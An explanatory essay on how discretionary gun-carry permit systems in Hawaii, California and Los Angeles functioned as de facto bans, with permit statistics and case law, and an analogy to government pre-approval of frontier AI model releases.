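# How Discretionary Licensing Becomes Prohibition, from Open-Carry Permits to Frontier AI

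## Permits to carry guns and permission to release AI models

In the United States, state law determines whether a person may carry a gun in public and whether they need a permit first. Most states that issue permits must give one to anyone who meets a published list of requirements. For a long time, a few states instead let an official, usually a police chief, sheriff or judge, refuse applicants who met every requirement. In several of those states, almost no ordinary applicant got a permit, so the law in practice banned carrying a gun in public even though it offered a license to do so.

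Lawmakers and researchers have proposed requiring AI companies to get government permission before they release their most capable models, and in 2026 the US government took control of some releases. The long history of gun permits shows what officials do with a roughly similar power. How far that history applies to AI depends on why officials refused permits, and on whether the same reasons would lead a federal department that deals with a handful of companies to refuse releases.

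### Four kinds of permit rule

Open carry means carrying a gun where other people can see it, typically in a hip holster, and concealed carry means carrying it out of sight, for instance under a shirt. Judges on the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used these definitions in *Baird v. Bonta* (2026), a case about California's law, and counted more than thirty states that generally allow open carry. The gun permits discussed here are for handguns, since rifles and shotguns often fall under separate rules.

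Permit rules come in four kinds. Under a permitless rule, anyone who may legally possess a gun may carry it. A shall-issue rule requires a permit, but officials must grant one to any applicant who meets the listed requirements, such as a clean record and a firearms course. A may-issue rule lets officials refuse an applicant who meets them all, most often for showing no special reason to carry. Other laws offer no permit at all. Illinois had a flat ban on carrying handguns in public until a federal appeals court struck it down, and in July 2013 the state passed a law requiring officials to license people who met basic requirements, as the judges noted in the Third Circuit's *Drake v. Filko* (2013), a case about New Jersey's permits.

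The difference between shall-issue and may-issue laws can depend on a verb and one vague phrase. Hawaii's statute provided that a county police chief "may grant" an open-carry license if the applicant had sufficiently indicated "the urgency or the need". The judges who upheld the statute in *Young v. State of Hawaii* (2021) pointed out that a police chief can check an applicant's age, citizenship and right to own a gun against the application and a database. The chief has to use judgment to decide whether a need is urgent, because no database records that.

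In June 2022, the Supreme Court's *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association, Inc. v. Bruen* ended New York's version of the may-issue rule and undercut the others. For concealed carry, the Court counted 43 states as shall-issue at the time, and six states and the District of Columbia as may-issue. Vermont, the remaining state, had no permit system because it required no permit. Twenty-five states, including Vermont, already let people carry concealed guns without a permit. The other 24 are also among the 43 because they still issued permits to people who wanted them.

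Three of the 43 states counted as shall-issue, Connecticut, Delaware and Rhode Island, had laws that gave officials some discretion over permits. The justices included them because they appeared to operate like the other shall-issue states. So a discretionary clause does not produce a ban by itself, and the wording of a law is a poor guide to how hard it is to get a permit.

Each of the seven may-issue jurisdictions had a need standard, meaning a requirement to show a special reason for the permit. This was the position just before the decision:

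| Jurisdiction | Who decided | Need standard | Did the permit cover open carry of a handgun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Sheriff or police chief | "Good cause" | Only in counties under 200,000 people, and only inside the county |
| Hawaii | County police chief | "Exceptional case" (concealed); "urgency or the need" (open) | Yes, under a separate license valid in one county |
| Maryland | State police | "Good and substantial reason" | Yes |
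| Massachusetts | Local police | "Good reason" | Yes |
| New Jersey | Police chief, then a judge | "Justifiable need" | Yes |
| New York | Licensing officer, usually a judge or police officer | "Proper cause" | No |
| District of Columbia | Police chief | "Proper reason" (blocked by a court since 2017) | No |

Present-day lists are different. Everytown, a gun-control group, shows in *Which states regulate the open carry of firearms?* that Maryland has since barred the open carry of handguns. Giffords, another gun-control group, now lists New Jersey among the states that prohibit it.

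The table also explains why the record on open-carry permits alone is thin. New York and the District of Columbia issued none. In Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey one permit covered both manners of carrying, so a count of permits cannot separate them. That leaves California and Hawaii. California's open-carry license was available only to the roughly 5 percent of residents who live in its smaller counties, and the state has no record of ever issuing one, according to a concurring opinion in the Ninth Circuit case. (The court vacated the panel's ruling in April 2026 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The California Department of Justice's *California's Firearm Open Carry Laws Currently Remain in Effect* (2026), a bulletin to police issued the next day, told them to go on enforcing the restrictions. The missing licenses are a matter of fact that the state conceded,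 and the vacated ruling is still a fair source for it.)

Anyone studying how officials use this discretion therefore also needs evidence from concealed-carry permits, and has to identify it as such. The substitution is reasonable because the same officials usually ran both systems under similar need standards, and the judges in *Young v. State of Hawaii* doubted that Hawaii's distinction between the two licenses mattered much. It is still imperfect, since a police chief might well feel differently about a gun that passers-by can see.

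### How to measure a de facto prohibition

Opponents of may-issue rules often call them bans. The Firearms Policy Coalition (2021), a gun-rights group, described Hawaii's system as a "de facto ban," arguing that virtually nobody ever showed enough need to get a license. Because the group is a party to the dispute, its claim remains an accusation until there are numbers to support it.

Under a testable definition, a licensing law is a de facto prohibition if ordinary applicants almost never obtain the license it offers. An ordinary applicant meets the basic legal requirements but has no special occupation, threat or connection to cite. Counting other applicants can make a system look more open than it is. One of the original plaintiffs in the Third Circuit case got his New Jersey permit in March 2013, while the appeal was pending, because he was a retired law enforcement officer. His permit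 is no evidence that a shopkeeper could get one.

Three measures help, and each has a weakness. The simplest is the number of permits per person, compared with a similar place that has a shall-issue rule. The count has to exclude permits that do not allow ordinary carrying. Robert Nash, one of the two men in the Supreme Court case, applied in 2014 to carry a handgun for self-defense and received a license only for hunting and target shooting, which could be miscounted as a grant. Permits per person also mean little in states where people can carry without a permit.

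The approval rate among ordinary applicants is a more precise measure, but it takes more work because somebody has to sort the applications by what each applicant could cite in support.

People who never apply are the hardest to count. Gun-rights groups told the court in the New Jersey case that some of their members had not applied because they could not show a justifiable need. Mark Baird, the plaintiff in the California case, alleged that his county's licensing authority told him it would issue no open-carry licenses, which would discourage most people from applying. Both are litigants' claims, and neither includes a number. The jump in applications after a jurisdiction drops its need standard can provide a better estimate.

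People who don't apply distort the overall approval rate, the figure that agencies most readily publish. In each of two hypothetical counties, 10,000 of the 100,000 adults meet the listed requirements and would like to carry a gun.

County A has a may-issue rule, and everyone knows that the sheriff turns down ordinary people. Sixty residents can cite a special reason, such as a documented threat or a police career. All sixty apply, and 54 get permits. Of the other 9,940 residents, only twelve apply, and the sheriff refuses them all. County B has a shall-issue rule. 6,000 qualified people apply there and all get permits, while another 2,000 apply and fail the background check or the course.

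| | County A (may-issue) | County B (shall-issue) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 72 | 8,000 |
| Permits granted | 54 | 6,000 |
| Overall approval rate | 75% | 75% |
| Approval rate among ordinary applicants | 0% | 100% |
| Permits per 100,000 adults | 54 | 6,000 |
| Qualified people who want to carry but never apply | 9,928 | 4,000 |

The overall approval rate is the same in both counties, though one of them has a de facto prohibition and the other plainly does not. (The 4,000 in County B are a reminder that people also stay away because of fees, courses and inertia, so the last row needs a comparison before it proves anything.)

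The arithmetic behind County A's respectable 75 percent is a weighted average. Write *w* for the share of applications that come from people with something special to cite, *s* for their approval rate, and *o* for the approval rate of ordinary applicants. Then

overall approval rate = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *o*

In County A, *w* is 60/72, *s* is 0.9 and *o* is zero, so the overall approval rate is 75 percent. If the twelve ordinary applicants hear about the sheriff's habits and also give up, *w* rises to 1 and the approval rate rises to 90 percent, although nobody has gained a permit. The sheriff looks more generous as more people who expect to be refused stop applying.

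The same caution applies to real figures. The Supreme Court treated Delaware as shall-issue in practice partly because the state had processed 5,680 concealed-carry applications and renewals in fiscal year 2022 and denied only 112, about 2 percent. Taken alone, that rate could describe County A after people with no hope of a permit had stopped applying, and counting renewals lowers it further because they come from people who already hold a permit. But the volume supports the Court's inference. Delaware has about a million residents, so the state handled well over 500 applications and renewals per 100,000 people in less than a year, which would be unlikely if ordinary people had given up applying.

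### Terms for controlling AI releases

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. Because today's frontier models become ordinary as better ones arrive, a law that uses the term has to tie it to a criterion. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, tied it to skill in cyber operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order left the definition of "covered frontier model" to agencies, gave them 60 days to write it, and called for a classified benchmarking process to decide which systems qualify. A developer may therefore be unable to tell from public documents whether its model is covered.

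Deployment, or release, means making a model available to users outside its developer. A company can do this through a public chatbot, through paid access for other firms' software, or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Publishing the weights is close to irreversible because anyone can copy them. With a chatbot or paid access, the company keeps the model on machines it controls and can switch off access.

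A government can require pre-approval, which means that a developer may not release a model until an authority approves it. A blocking power is weaker, because the developer may release the model unless the authority, or a court at its request, forbids it. The two can look alike when the authority decides everything on time. When it doesn't, an understaffed office with a pre-approval power stops a release by failing to decide, whereas an office with a blocking power has to act, and perhaps persuade a judge, before anything stops. The default on silence is what the law prescribes when the authority fails to decide in time.

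Other arrangements are weaker. The 2026 order asked companies to give the government 30 days to examine a covered model before its release to other trusted partners, and the Congressional Research Service described this as voluntary and short of licensing. Some bills would require testing before a model's release, but that is pre-approval only if someone can forbid the release based on the results.

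A rule can require pre-approval without being may-issue. Every permit to carry a gun is a form of pre-approval, even a shall-issue permit, because the applicant must wait for it. Under a may-issue rule, the official can also refuse someone who has met the listed requirements. An AI law could require pre-approval but oblige the agency to approve every model that passes a published set of tests. A law that gave the agency only the power to block models, but let it do so for any reason it found persuasive, might well leave officials more room for arbitrary choice.

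Carry permits and AI licensing can put applicants in the same legal position. The activity is unlawful until an official approves it, the test leaves room for judgment, and the applicant bears the burden of any delay. AI licensing has almost no track record, but carry permits have more than a century of one, across many offices that applied similar wording with different results. The main difference is in the applicants. A sheriff may have thousands of potential applicants, while a federal department would face a few AI companies, each with its own lawyers and lobbyists. If there are only five applicants, refusing one excludes a fifth of the field and helps the other four, and the approval rate won't reveal whether the official thought the model was dangerous or simply disliked the company. A company that expects a refusal might also hold a model back, or weaken it before applying, and outsiders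 would have no more record of that decision than they have of the 9,928 people in County A.

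## Tests of need that ordinary applicants cannot pass

Of the seven need standards, Hawaii's can be studied closely because the state published yearly counts of the people who got licenses, and its attorney general eventually explained in writing what the standard's terms meant. Before 2022, section 134-9 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes let a county police chief license a citizen aged 21 or over who could legally own a gun and who also passed several less objective tests.

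### Section 134-9, phrase by phrase

Hawaii has long required people to justify carrying weapons. In 1852, decades before annexation, its legislature made it punishable to carry a pistol or a bowie knife "unless good cause be shown." In 1927 the legislature borrowed from a model law, the Uniform Firearms Act, and offered a license to people with "good reason to fear an injury" or some "other proper reason." According to *Young v. State of Hawaii*, two later acts produced the modern wording. A 1933 act limited concealed carry to an "exceptional case," and a 1961 act created a separate license for open carry.

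An applicant for a concealed-carry license had to show an "exceptional case" as well as a reason to fear injury. The first requirement by itself limits the number of licenses, because a reason that thousands of residents share is not exceptional. Under the 1927 wording, which had no such limit, a shopkeeper with good reason to fear robbery could qualify even if every other shopkeeper on the street had the same reason.

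The main test for open carry was **"the urgency or the need,"** which the statute did not define. George Young's lawyers, Beck and Stamboulieh (2021), asked the Supreme Court to hear his case in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*. They wrote that the state first tried to define the test in September 2018, 57 years after the legislature wrote the open-carry provision. In a formal opinion, Hawaii's attorney general, Russell Suzuki, concluded that applicants must have a need for protection that "substantially exceeds" that of ordinary law-abiding citizens. Hochberg, Michel and colleagues (2019), lawyers in a later lawsuit, attached the opinion to their *Request for Judicial Notice in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

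That comparison excludes applicants with ordinary needs by definition, regardless of their training or conduct. It also doesn't account for how dangerous a place is. If robberies doubled across Honolulu, every resident would have a stronger reason to carry a gun, but no more of them would qualify, because the baseline would have risen too. Suzuki cited a New York ruling that living or working in a high-crime area was not enough to qualify.

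An open-carry applicant also had to be "engaged in the protection of life and property." Read narrowly, this covers only people paid to protect others. Suzuki preferred a broader reading, in which a person can be engaged in an activity without being employed to do it, and he pointed out that nearby provisions refer to people "engaged in" hunting. The Senate committee behind the 1961 act had also written of guards or watchmen "and/or" persons engaged in protection. Even so, Suzuki used the phrase to rule out applicants with only a general concern for safety.

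Suzuki's examples of people who could still qualify include a person whose abusive former partner has violated protective orders, a stalking victim or political activist facing credible death threats, a witness against a violent organization, and a worker who stocks cash machines. Nearly everyone on the list can point to a particular person who threatens them or to a job that attracts robbers.

**"Good moral character" and "may grant."** An applicant who passed the test of need could still fail on character. In Suzuki's view, recent allegations of domestic violence could be enough, even without charges. Because a chief "may" grant the license, the chief could also refuse a fully qualified applicant for another reason. Suzuki said chiefs could not use this discretion arbitrarily, use it to "effectively nullify" the license, or reserve licenses for security guards. They were to write down their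 reasons and report them to his department.

### The county police rule of 1997

In October 1997, Hawaii County, which covers the island of Hawaii, issued rules for carry licenses that treated open carry as something for "private detectives and security guards," roughly the restriction Suzuki later prohibited. The chief could cancel a license when the holder's job ended. Licensees could carry only while performing their duties or within their assigned area, so a guard had no right to carry a gun on the way home. The county's definition of a firearm also included mortars, bombs and cannons, whereas the state statute covered pistols and revolvers.

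The rule tested applicants' employment instead of their need. A stalking victim with documented death threats would fail, while a newly hired guard whom nobody had threatened would pass. Suzuki rejected the county's reading in 2018, and the Ninth Circuit judges observed that the state statute would have overridden the county rule anyway.

Hawaii's other three counties told the court that they had never required a particular occupation. In 2020 they still refused all twelve of their private applicants, and Hawaii County refused all eleven of its own. The state's vaguer wording was enough to keep private applicants from getting licenses, even without an explicit rule reserving them for guards.

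### George Young's applications

George Young, a retired police officer from Hilo, applied twice in 2011 for a license to carry a handgun, openly or concealed. He cited "personal security, self-preservation and defense" and the protection of his family and property. The Hawaii County police chief, Harry Kubojiri, refused both times because Young had not shown an exceptional case or any urgency. Young's reasons would also have failed Suzuki's test, since almost any resident could have given them.

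Young sued without a lawyer in 2012. Courts had dismissed two earlier suits of his, and a federal district judge dismissed this one too. In July 2018, a divided three-judge Ninth Circuit panel ruled in his favor. The majority read "engaged in the protection of life and property" narrowly, as limiting open carry to people like security guards, and held that a law with that limit violates the Second Amendment.

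Suzuki issued his opinion seven weeks later, rejecting the reading on which Young had won. Beck and Stamboulieh stressed that it appeared only days before the state and county asked a larger panel to rehear the case. The timing is somewhat suspicious, but Suzuki's argument from the text is fair.

Eleven judges reheard the case and ruled against Young in March 2021, by seven votes to four. The majority held that the Second Amendment gives no general right to carry a gun openly in public, so the statute was lawful. They also rejected his argument that the chief's discretion was a "prior restraint," a doctrine from free-speech law. They examined only the statute as written because, in their view, Young had not properly challenged how the county applied it. They therefore did not decide whether the chiefs' long record of refusals was consistent with the law. Judge Ryan Nelson, dissenting, thought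 Young had raised the issue, and he called the county's rules "brazenly unconstitutional."

The Supreme Court held Young's petition while it decided the New York case. On June 30, 2022, a week after that decision, it sent his case back to the Ninth Circuit for reconsideration. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the order overturned Hawaii's law, which was closer to its practical effect than to its legal form. The legislature then rewrote section 134-9, and by 2023 the section, *Licenses to carry* (Hawaii Revised Statutes, 2023), provided that a police chief "shall grant" a concealed-carry license to applicants who meet its criteria.

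### Who got licenses in Hawaii

In 2020, Hawaii's police chiefs granted carry licenses to 123 of 124 applicants employed by private security firms, according to Maui Now's *Maui Firearm Permit Applications Soar to Near Record Levels in 2020*, which summarized the attorney general's annual report. The chiefs refused all 23 private applicants: eleven in Hawaii County, seven in Honolulu, four on Kauai and one on Maui.

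Other years were similar. Paul Perrone, the department's chief of research, compiled the annual reports. *Firearm Registrations in Hawaii, 2003* (Perrone, 2004) records one private applicant, whom the police chief turned down at his "sole discretion." *Firearm Registrations in Hawaii, 2004* (Perrone, 2005) records five, all from Honolulu. The table adds figures for 2012 from an exhibit to Hochberg and colleagues' filing, 2013 from the Associated Press (2014), 2017 from *Firearm Registrations in Hawaii, 2017* (Perrone, 2018), and 2021 from *Firearm Registrations in Hawaii, 2021* (Perrone, 2022).

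| Year | Security employees licensed | Security employees refused | Private applicants | Private applicants licensed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 249 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 2004 | 263 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2012 | 168 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 2013 | 205 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 2017 | 225 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| 2020 | 123 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| 2021 | 124 | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| Total | 1,357 | 14 | 77 | 3 |

In these seven years the chiefs approved 99 percent of the security employees and about 4 percent of everyone else. Some of these private applicants may have had a documented threat to cite, so they may not all have been ordinary applicants. The three who succeeded may well have had such a threat, in which case the approval rate for ordinary applicants was zero.

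Hawaii's 2020 approval rate is a real example of how a weighted average can make licensing look generous, as it did in County A. The overall rate was about 84 percent because security employees made up 124 of the 147 applicants, but no private applicant succeeded.

The same police departments were far more permissive when the law gave them a list of disqualifications to check. In 2020 they issued permits for 25,024 of 26,122 applications to acquire guns, or 95.8 percent, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *25K Firearm Permits Issued Statewide in 2020*. General hostility to gun owners is therefore a poor explanation for why the chiefs refused almost everyone who asked to carry a gun.

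Hawaii has about 1.1 million residents aged 21 or over, but it received only 23 private applications in a year, very few even for a state where carrying guns was never common. Some people who had not applied under the need standard did so once it was gone. By the end of 2025, 3,764 private residents held a concealed-carry license, according to the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Firearms* (2026).

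### Four permits in two decades

Accounts of Hawaii's system often give a total of four permits in about twenty years, which seems to conflict with the 123 licenses issued in 2020 alone. The lower number comes from a footnote in the 2018 panel's opinion, which Beck and Stamboulieh quoted. The judges counted concealed-carry licenses over the previous eighteen years and left out licenses for security guards.

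Three of the four can be traced. Suzuki found two in the report for 2001, which did not specify whether the licenses were for open or concealed carry. The police chief on Kauai approved a third in 2013. If the panel counted all three, the fourth dates from one of the years missing from the table.

The count also needs updating, to six private licenses in 22 years. Beck and Stamboulieh found none in the reports for 2018 to 2020, and Kauai's chief granted two in 2021. When Beck told the *Star-Advertiser* in June 2022 that there had been only four, the report for 2021 was not due out for another two months. He has less excuse for claiming in the petition that Hawaii had denied every application in the nine years since Young sued, which overlooks the 2013 Kauai license and well over a thousand licenses for guards.

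These figures don't show how many private residents ever got an open-carry license. From 2004, the reports counted private applications for concealed carry only, and the report for 2018 dropped the word "concealed". Suzuki used this gap to argue that there was little evidence for the panel's belief that only guards had ever received open-carry licenses. He was right about the evidence, but he didn't identify any private resident who had received one, and the number is most likely zero or very close to it.

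All three private licenses in the table came from Kauai, although every county applied the same statute. This suggests that the outcome depended partly on who interpreted the law, though Kauai's chiefs also refused two private applicants in 2017 and four in 2020. Perrone noticed something similar in 2004 with permits to acquire guns. Hawaii County's rejection rate rose to 4.9 percent, from an average of 2.5 percent over the previous four years. Police staff thought the most likely cause was a change of supervisors, who may have differed over what counted as a "crime of violence."

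### Need standards in New York, New Jersey, Maryland and the District of Columbia

Suzuki took his comparison with ordinary citizens from court rulings on the laws of New York, New Jersey and Maryland, which he considered virtually identical to Hawaii's. The laws differed more in wording than in effect. New York's "proper cause" meant a special need for self-protection that set the applicant apart from the general community. New Jersey's stricter "justifiable need" required applicants to show specific threats or previous attacks, and that a permit was the only way to avoid the danger, so an official could refuse someone in real danger who could have moved house instead.

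Maryland required a milder-sounding "good and substantial reason," and its statute gave the example of a reasonable precaution against "apprehended danger." In practice, the state also looked for a danger beyond what ordinary citizens face. The District of Columbia required "good reason to fear injury," almost the same words as Hawaii's 1927 law, but the D.C. Council defined the phrase as a special need distinguishable from that of the general community. An anxious shopkeeper could therefore qualify or be refused under the same phrase, depending on whether the law also required his need to differ from everyone else's.

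In 2017, the District's federal appeals court called the good-reason law "necessarily a total ban on most D.C. residents' right to carry a gun." The court could reach that view without permit counts, because the law required applicants to show a greater need than most residents have, a test that most residents fail by definition.

A comparative standard doesn't determine how many licenses officials issue to everyone else. Beck and Stamboulieh, who had good reason to make the New York and Hawaii laws look alike, conceded that New York had issued some permits and said Hawaii had a permitting system "in name only." But New York's total could include retired officers, business owners who carried cash, and holders of restricted licenses like Robert Nash's. Hawaii's annual reports are useful because they count security employees separately from everyone else.

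### The defense that legislators wanted it this way

States with need standards denied that their officials were abusing their discretion. They argued that legislators had decided few people should carry guns in public, and that a police chief who refused an ordinary applicant was following that decision. Hawaii's lawyer, Neal Katyal, told the Ninth Circuit that the state's law was not a flat ban because people with good cause could carry, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Ruling upholds Hawaii's limits on carrying guns in public* (2021). Federal appeals courts upheld the need standards in New York, New Jersey and Maryland in 2012 and 2013.

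For ordinary applicants, the texts support this defense. The 1852 act condemned "the habit of carrying deadly weapons" as dangerous to life and the public peace, and a legislature that offers a license only in an "exceptional case" plainly expects most people to go without. Kubojiri could refuse Young without distorting the statute. A legislature can deliberately create a de facto prohibition, and the officials who enforce it may be acting in good faith. Whether such a law is constitutional is a separate question, which the Supreme Court answered in 2022.

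The defense is weaker for people with unusual needs. The 1961 committee report suggests that legislators wanted some people besides guards to qualify, and Suzuki's list describes situations that must arise every year in a state of that size. Yet Hawaii County's lawyer admitted in court that the county had never granted a concealed-carry license. The county's 1997 rule also had no basis in the statute.

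The 2020 refusals are harder to judge, because perhaps none of the 23 applicants had a special need. If each applicant had a 10 percent chance of facing a threat of the kind on Suzuki's list, and the chiefs had followed his reading, the chance that no one would get a license was about 9 percent (0.9^23). If each had a 20 percent chance, it was 0.6 percent. The figures are therefore suspicious but not conclusive. People in real danger may also have decided not to apply because they knew how earlier applications had ended.

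The chiefs' written reasons could settle the matter, and Suzuki had asked for them in 2018. In his report for 2021, Perrone sorted the 599 refusals of permits to acquire guns into more than seventy categories, including one for murder and another for two people who had warrants for unpaid fines and a connection to medical marijuana. For the 19 private residents refused permits to carry a gun, he listed only the county and that the chief had refused.

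## Licenses that exist on paper and are never issued

Hawaii's police chiefs could refuse nearly everyone because the law required applicants to show an unusual need. Open-carry licenses have been even rarer in California, where the standard is easier to meet. California dropped its "good cause" test after the Supreme Court's 2022 decision, so a general wish for self-defense became reason enough. A sheriff or police chief in an eligible county "shall issue" the license to anyone who meets the listed criteria, such as completing a firearms course, but the state has no record of anyone getting one.

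### What the California license would allow

Only the thirty California counties with fewer than 200,000 people can issue an open-carry license. It is valid only in the county that issues it, whereas a concealed-carry license is valid statewide. The largest of these counties, El Dorado, has 192,823 residents, so a holder could carry openly only where at most about 0.5 percent of Californians live.

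For decades, Californians had little need for an open-carry license. According to the Ninth Circuit panel in *Baird v. Bonta*, the state first restricted carrying loaded guns in 1967, in response to armed protests by the Black Panther Party. People could still carry an unloaded handgun in a holster without a license until the state banned that in 2012.

Low demand could therefore explain why there are few licenses, but it is a poor explanation for why there are none. About two million people live in the thirty counties. If one in 10,000 of them wanted to carry a gun openly near home, there would be about 200 potential applicants.

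### Where an application fails

Sheriffs and police chiefs issue the licenses, but the state attorney general writes the application form. An applicant needs both offices to cooperate, and each can point to the other when nothing happens. SCVNews' *California Gun Owners Fight Open Carry Restrictions*, which dates from the "good cause" years, describes two men from rural northern counties who went to federal court over this. They said they could not even start an application because the state did not give sheriffs the necessary forms. (Mark Baird was probably one of the two, so his later case may not be independent evidence.)

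The state says people can apply for an open-carry license on its standard 17-page form. The form's heading refers to a license to carry "a weapon capable of being concealed," which technically covers open carry, since California's statutes use almost the same phrase for handguns in general. But Judge Kenneth Lee counted 67 uses of "concealed" or "CCW" ("concealed carry weapon") on the form, and none of "open carry." According to a passage in small print, a "CCW license" in a small county can allow a person to carry a handgun "loaded and exposed." Lee compared this to a city that requires people to fill out a demolition form to build a fence.

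Someone who worked this out would still have to persuade the sheriff. Baird says he tried several times to apply in Siskiyou County, which has about 42,000 residents. If officials there did tell him they would not issue any open-carry licenses, they did not need to find fault with his application or even read it.

People who give up at any of these points leave almost no record. A Californian who never finds the right form, or who hears from the sheriff's office that applying is pointless, has no written refusal to appeal and is not counted as refused.

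### The ruling in *Baird v. Bonta*

Baird sued the California attorney general in 2019. On January 2, 2026, two of three judges ruled in his favor on the state's larger counties, where about 95 percent of Californians live and no open-carry license is available. Judge Lawrence VanDyke, writing for the majority, applied the Supreme Court's 2022 test, which requires a government to show that a gun restriction fits the country's historical tradition. He found no founding-era law against open carry. Several nineteenth-century state courts had upheld bans on concealed carry but insisted that people must remain free to carry openly.

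California argued that Baird was only challenging a licensing system. VanDyke replied that if a state denied driver's licenses to 95 percent of its drivers, nobody would describe the result as mere licensing. But the ban he was describing appears in the statute, so it is much easier to prove than one that depends on forms and sheriffs' habits.

Lee addressed the forms and habits in a concurrence that VanDyke joined, writing that California had "apparently resorted to subterfuge" to keep people from using the license. The form is good evidence that applicants would be confused, but weaker evidence of intent. Officials may have written it for concealed carry, the license nearly all applicants want, and neglected open carry. But by 2026 the state had been defending Baird's suit for almost seven years, which was enough time to add an open-carry box to the form.

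Judge N. Randy Smith dissented on the larger counties. He read the Supreme Court as forbidding only a total ban on public carry, and Californians can get a concealed-carry license in every county. Nineteenth-century legislatures banned concealed carry because people associated it with criminals. Smith thought a modern legislature could ban open carry instead, now that many people find a visible gun more alarming. A federal appeals court had upheld New York's open-carry ban on similar grounds in September 2025. The disagreement is about whether open and concealed carry are interchangeable. VanDyke's sources suggest that judges in the 1840s did not think so. Smith's argument depends on how broadly the Supreme Court meant its summary of those same sources.

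Smith and the majority also disagreed about the remedy. If the ban had to be struck down, Smith would have deleted the population limit and the one-county limit from the statute, leaving a single open-carry license valid statewide. The majority refused because the legislature had never chosen such a system and California had not asked for it.

### Why the rural license escaped review

The judges did not decide whether rural officials were unlawfully withholding the license. Baird's complaint that his county would not issue licenses was an as-applied challenge, which attacks what officials do with a law, rather than a facial challenge to the law as written. The trial judge dismissed it because Baird had sued the attorney general, who does not issue licenses, and not the local officials who do. Baird declined to add them. His opening brief on appeal didn't contest the dismissal, so the panel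 treated the claim as waived.

The remaining claim, a facial challenge, failed. The statute says "shall issue," and all three judges accepted that a shall-issue license can be constitutional. Baird could not rely on the fact that no one had received a license, because that is evidence of how the statute works in practice, and the facial challenge depended on its wording.

FindLaw, a legal information site, concluded that an applicant who wants a ruling on the refusal to issue licenses would have to bring a new as-applied case. No one appears to have done so. A suit would be easier to win with a completed form and a written refusal, which the existing procedure makes hard to obtain.

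The panel's ruling on the larger counties never took effect either. The California Department of Justice told police on January 7 that the ruling would have no force until the Ninth Circuit issued its mandate, the formal order that ends an appeal. The court had not issued the mandate by April 15, when it ordered a rehearing and vacated the opinion.

Eleven judges reheard the case on June 3. Bloomberg Law's *California Open-Carry Ban Challenge Features High Court Footnote* (2026) reported that they focused on footnote 9 of the Supreme Court's 2022 decision. There, the justices declined to cast doubt on shall-issue licensing in general but left room to challenge systems in which long waits or exorbitant fees keep ordinary citizens from carrying guns.

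Duncan Johnson of the gun-rights site AmmoLand News wrote a detailed, openly partisan account of the Ninth Circuit argument. Baird's lawyer, Amy Bellantoni, told the judges, "This is not a licensing challenge," so they may well leave the rural license alone again. California's lawyer, Samuel Harbert, relied on concealed-carry licenses being available in every county. When a judge asked how many the state had issued, Harbert said he wasn't sure. Observers from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, expected Baird to lose. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

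The number Harbert didn't have matters to his argument. If a state may ban open carry because it licenses concealed carry, people must be able to get that license in practice. This has been difficult in the state's most populous county.

### Waiting for a license in Los Angeles County

In September 2025 the Justice Department sued the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department over its handling of concealed-carry licenses. The complaint, *United States v. Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department* (2025), accuses the sheriff of denying people their rights through "a deliberate pattern of unconscionable delay." The accusation is unproven, but the figures behind it come from data the sheriff's department supplied. They show the status, as of May 8, 2025, of applications received between January 2, 2024, and March 31, 2025.

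| Outcome of new applications | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| License issued | 2 | 0.05% |
| Refused | 2 | 0.05% |
| Withdrawn | 1,210 | 30.4% |
| Still pending | 2,768 | 69.5% |
| Total | 3,982 | 100% |

Neither the refusal rate nor the approval rate is a useful measure of how hard Los Angeles makes it to get a license. The refusal rate is about a fortieth of Delaware's 2 percent, which makes Los Angeles look like one of the easiest places in the country to get a license. The approval rate among decided applications is 50 percent, but the department had decided only four.

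California law requires an in-person interview for new applicants. The licensing authority must make an initial decision within 90 days of receiving a completed application. Its final decision is due by day 120 or 30 days after the state reports on the applicant's background, whichever is later. In Los Angeles, applicants did not get a license when the authority missed these deadlines, and the median applicant waited 372 days just for the next step after filing, usually an interview. The longest wait was about 1,030 days, and the authority had scheduled some interviews for as late as November 2026.

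Pending applications that arrived after February 7, 2025, were not yet late, because they were less than 90 days old when the data ended. If applications came in at a steady rate, at most about 460 of the 2,768 were that recent, and the remaining 2,300 or so should have had an initial decision.

The mean wait was 281 days, well below the median of 372, which is unusual for a queue. The slower half of applicants waited at least 372 days, so the faster half averaged at most 190. Some people evidently got through the first stage much sooner than others, and the federal lawyers did not explain why. The reason could be harmless, such as canceled appointments that went to recent applicants.

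The withdrawals are also hard to interpret. The federal lawyers wrote that applicants withdrew for various reasons, often after many months. Some presumably lost patience or moved away. Others may have learned that they would fail the background check and withdrawn before the department could refuse them.

The Justice Department's press release, *Civil Rights Division Files the First Department of Justice Affirmative Lawsuit*, made the record look worse than the complaint did by citing "only two approvals from over 8,000 applications." More than half of those applications were renewals. The two approvals in the complaint were among new applications only, and the complaint does not include the number of renewals approved.

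### The sheriff's department's answer

The sheriff's department disputed the figures. Its spokesperson, Nicole Nishida, said it had complied with state and local law and was issuing permits "at a significantly increased rate," according to WTOP's *Justice Department lawsuit alleges Los Angeles sheriff processes concealed carry licenses too slowly* (2025). The department also blamed a backlog inherited by the current administration, Police1's *DOJ sues LASD over delays in concealed carry permit approvals* reported. Sheriff Robert Luna took office in December 2022.

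Both sides' numbers could be right. The federal figures cover only people who applied in January 2024 or later. If the department was processing applications in order, it could have issued hundreds of licenses in 2024 to people who applied in 2022 or 2023, and none of those would appear in the table. With a year-long backlog, it would not have reached an application filed in January 2024 until early 2025.

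The renewals also give the department some support, because people can renew only a license they already hold. The department received about 4,265 renewal applications in fifteen months. A California license usually lasts two years, so at that rate roughly 6,800 people would apply to renew over a full cycle. The department must therefore have licensed several thousand people at some point, which is very different from rural California's record on open carry.

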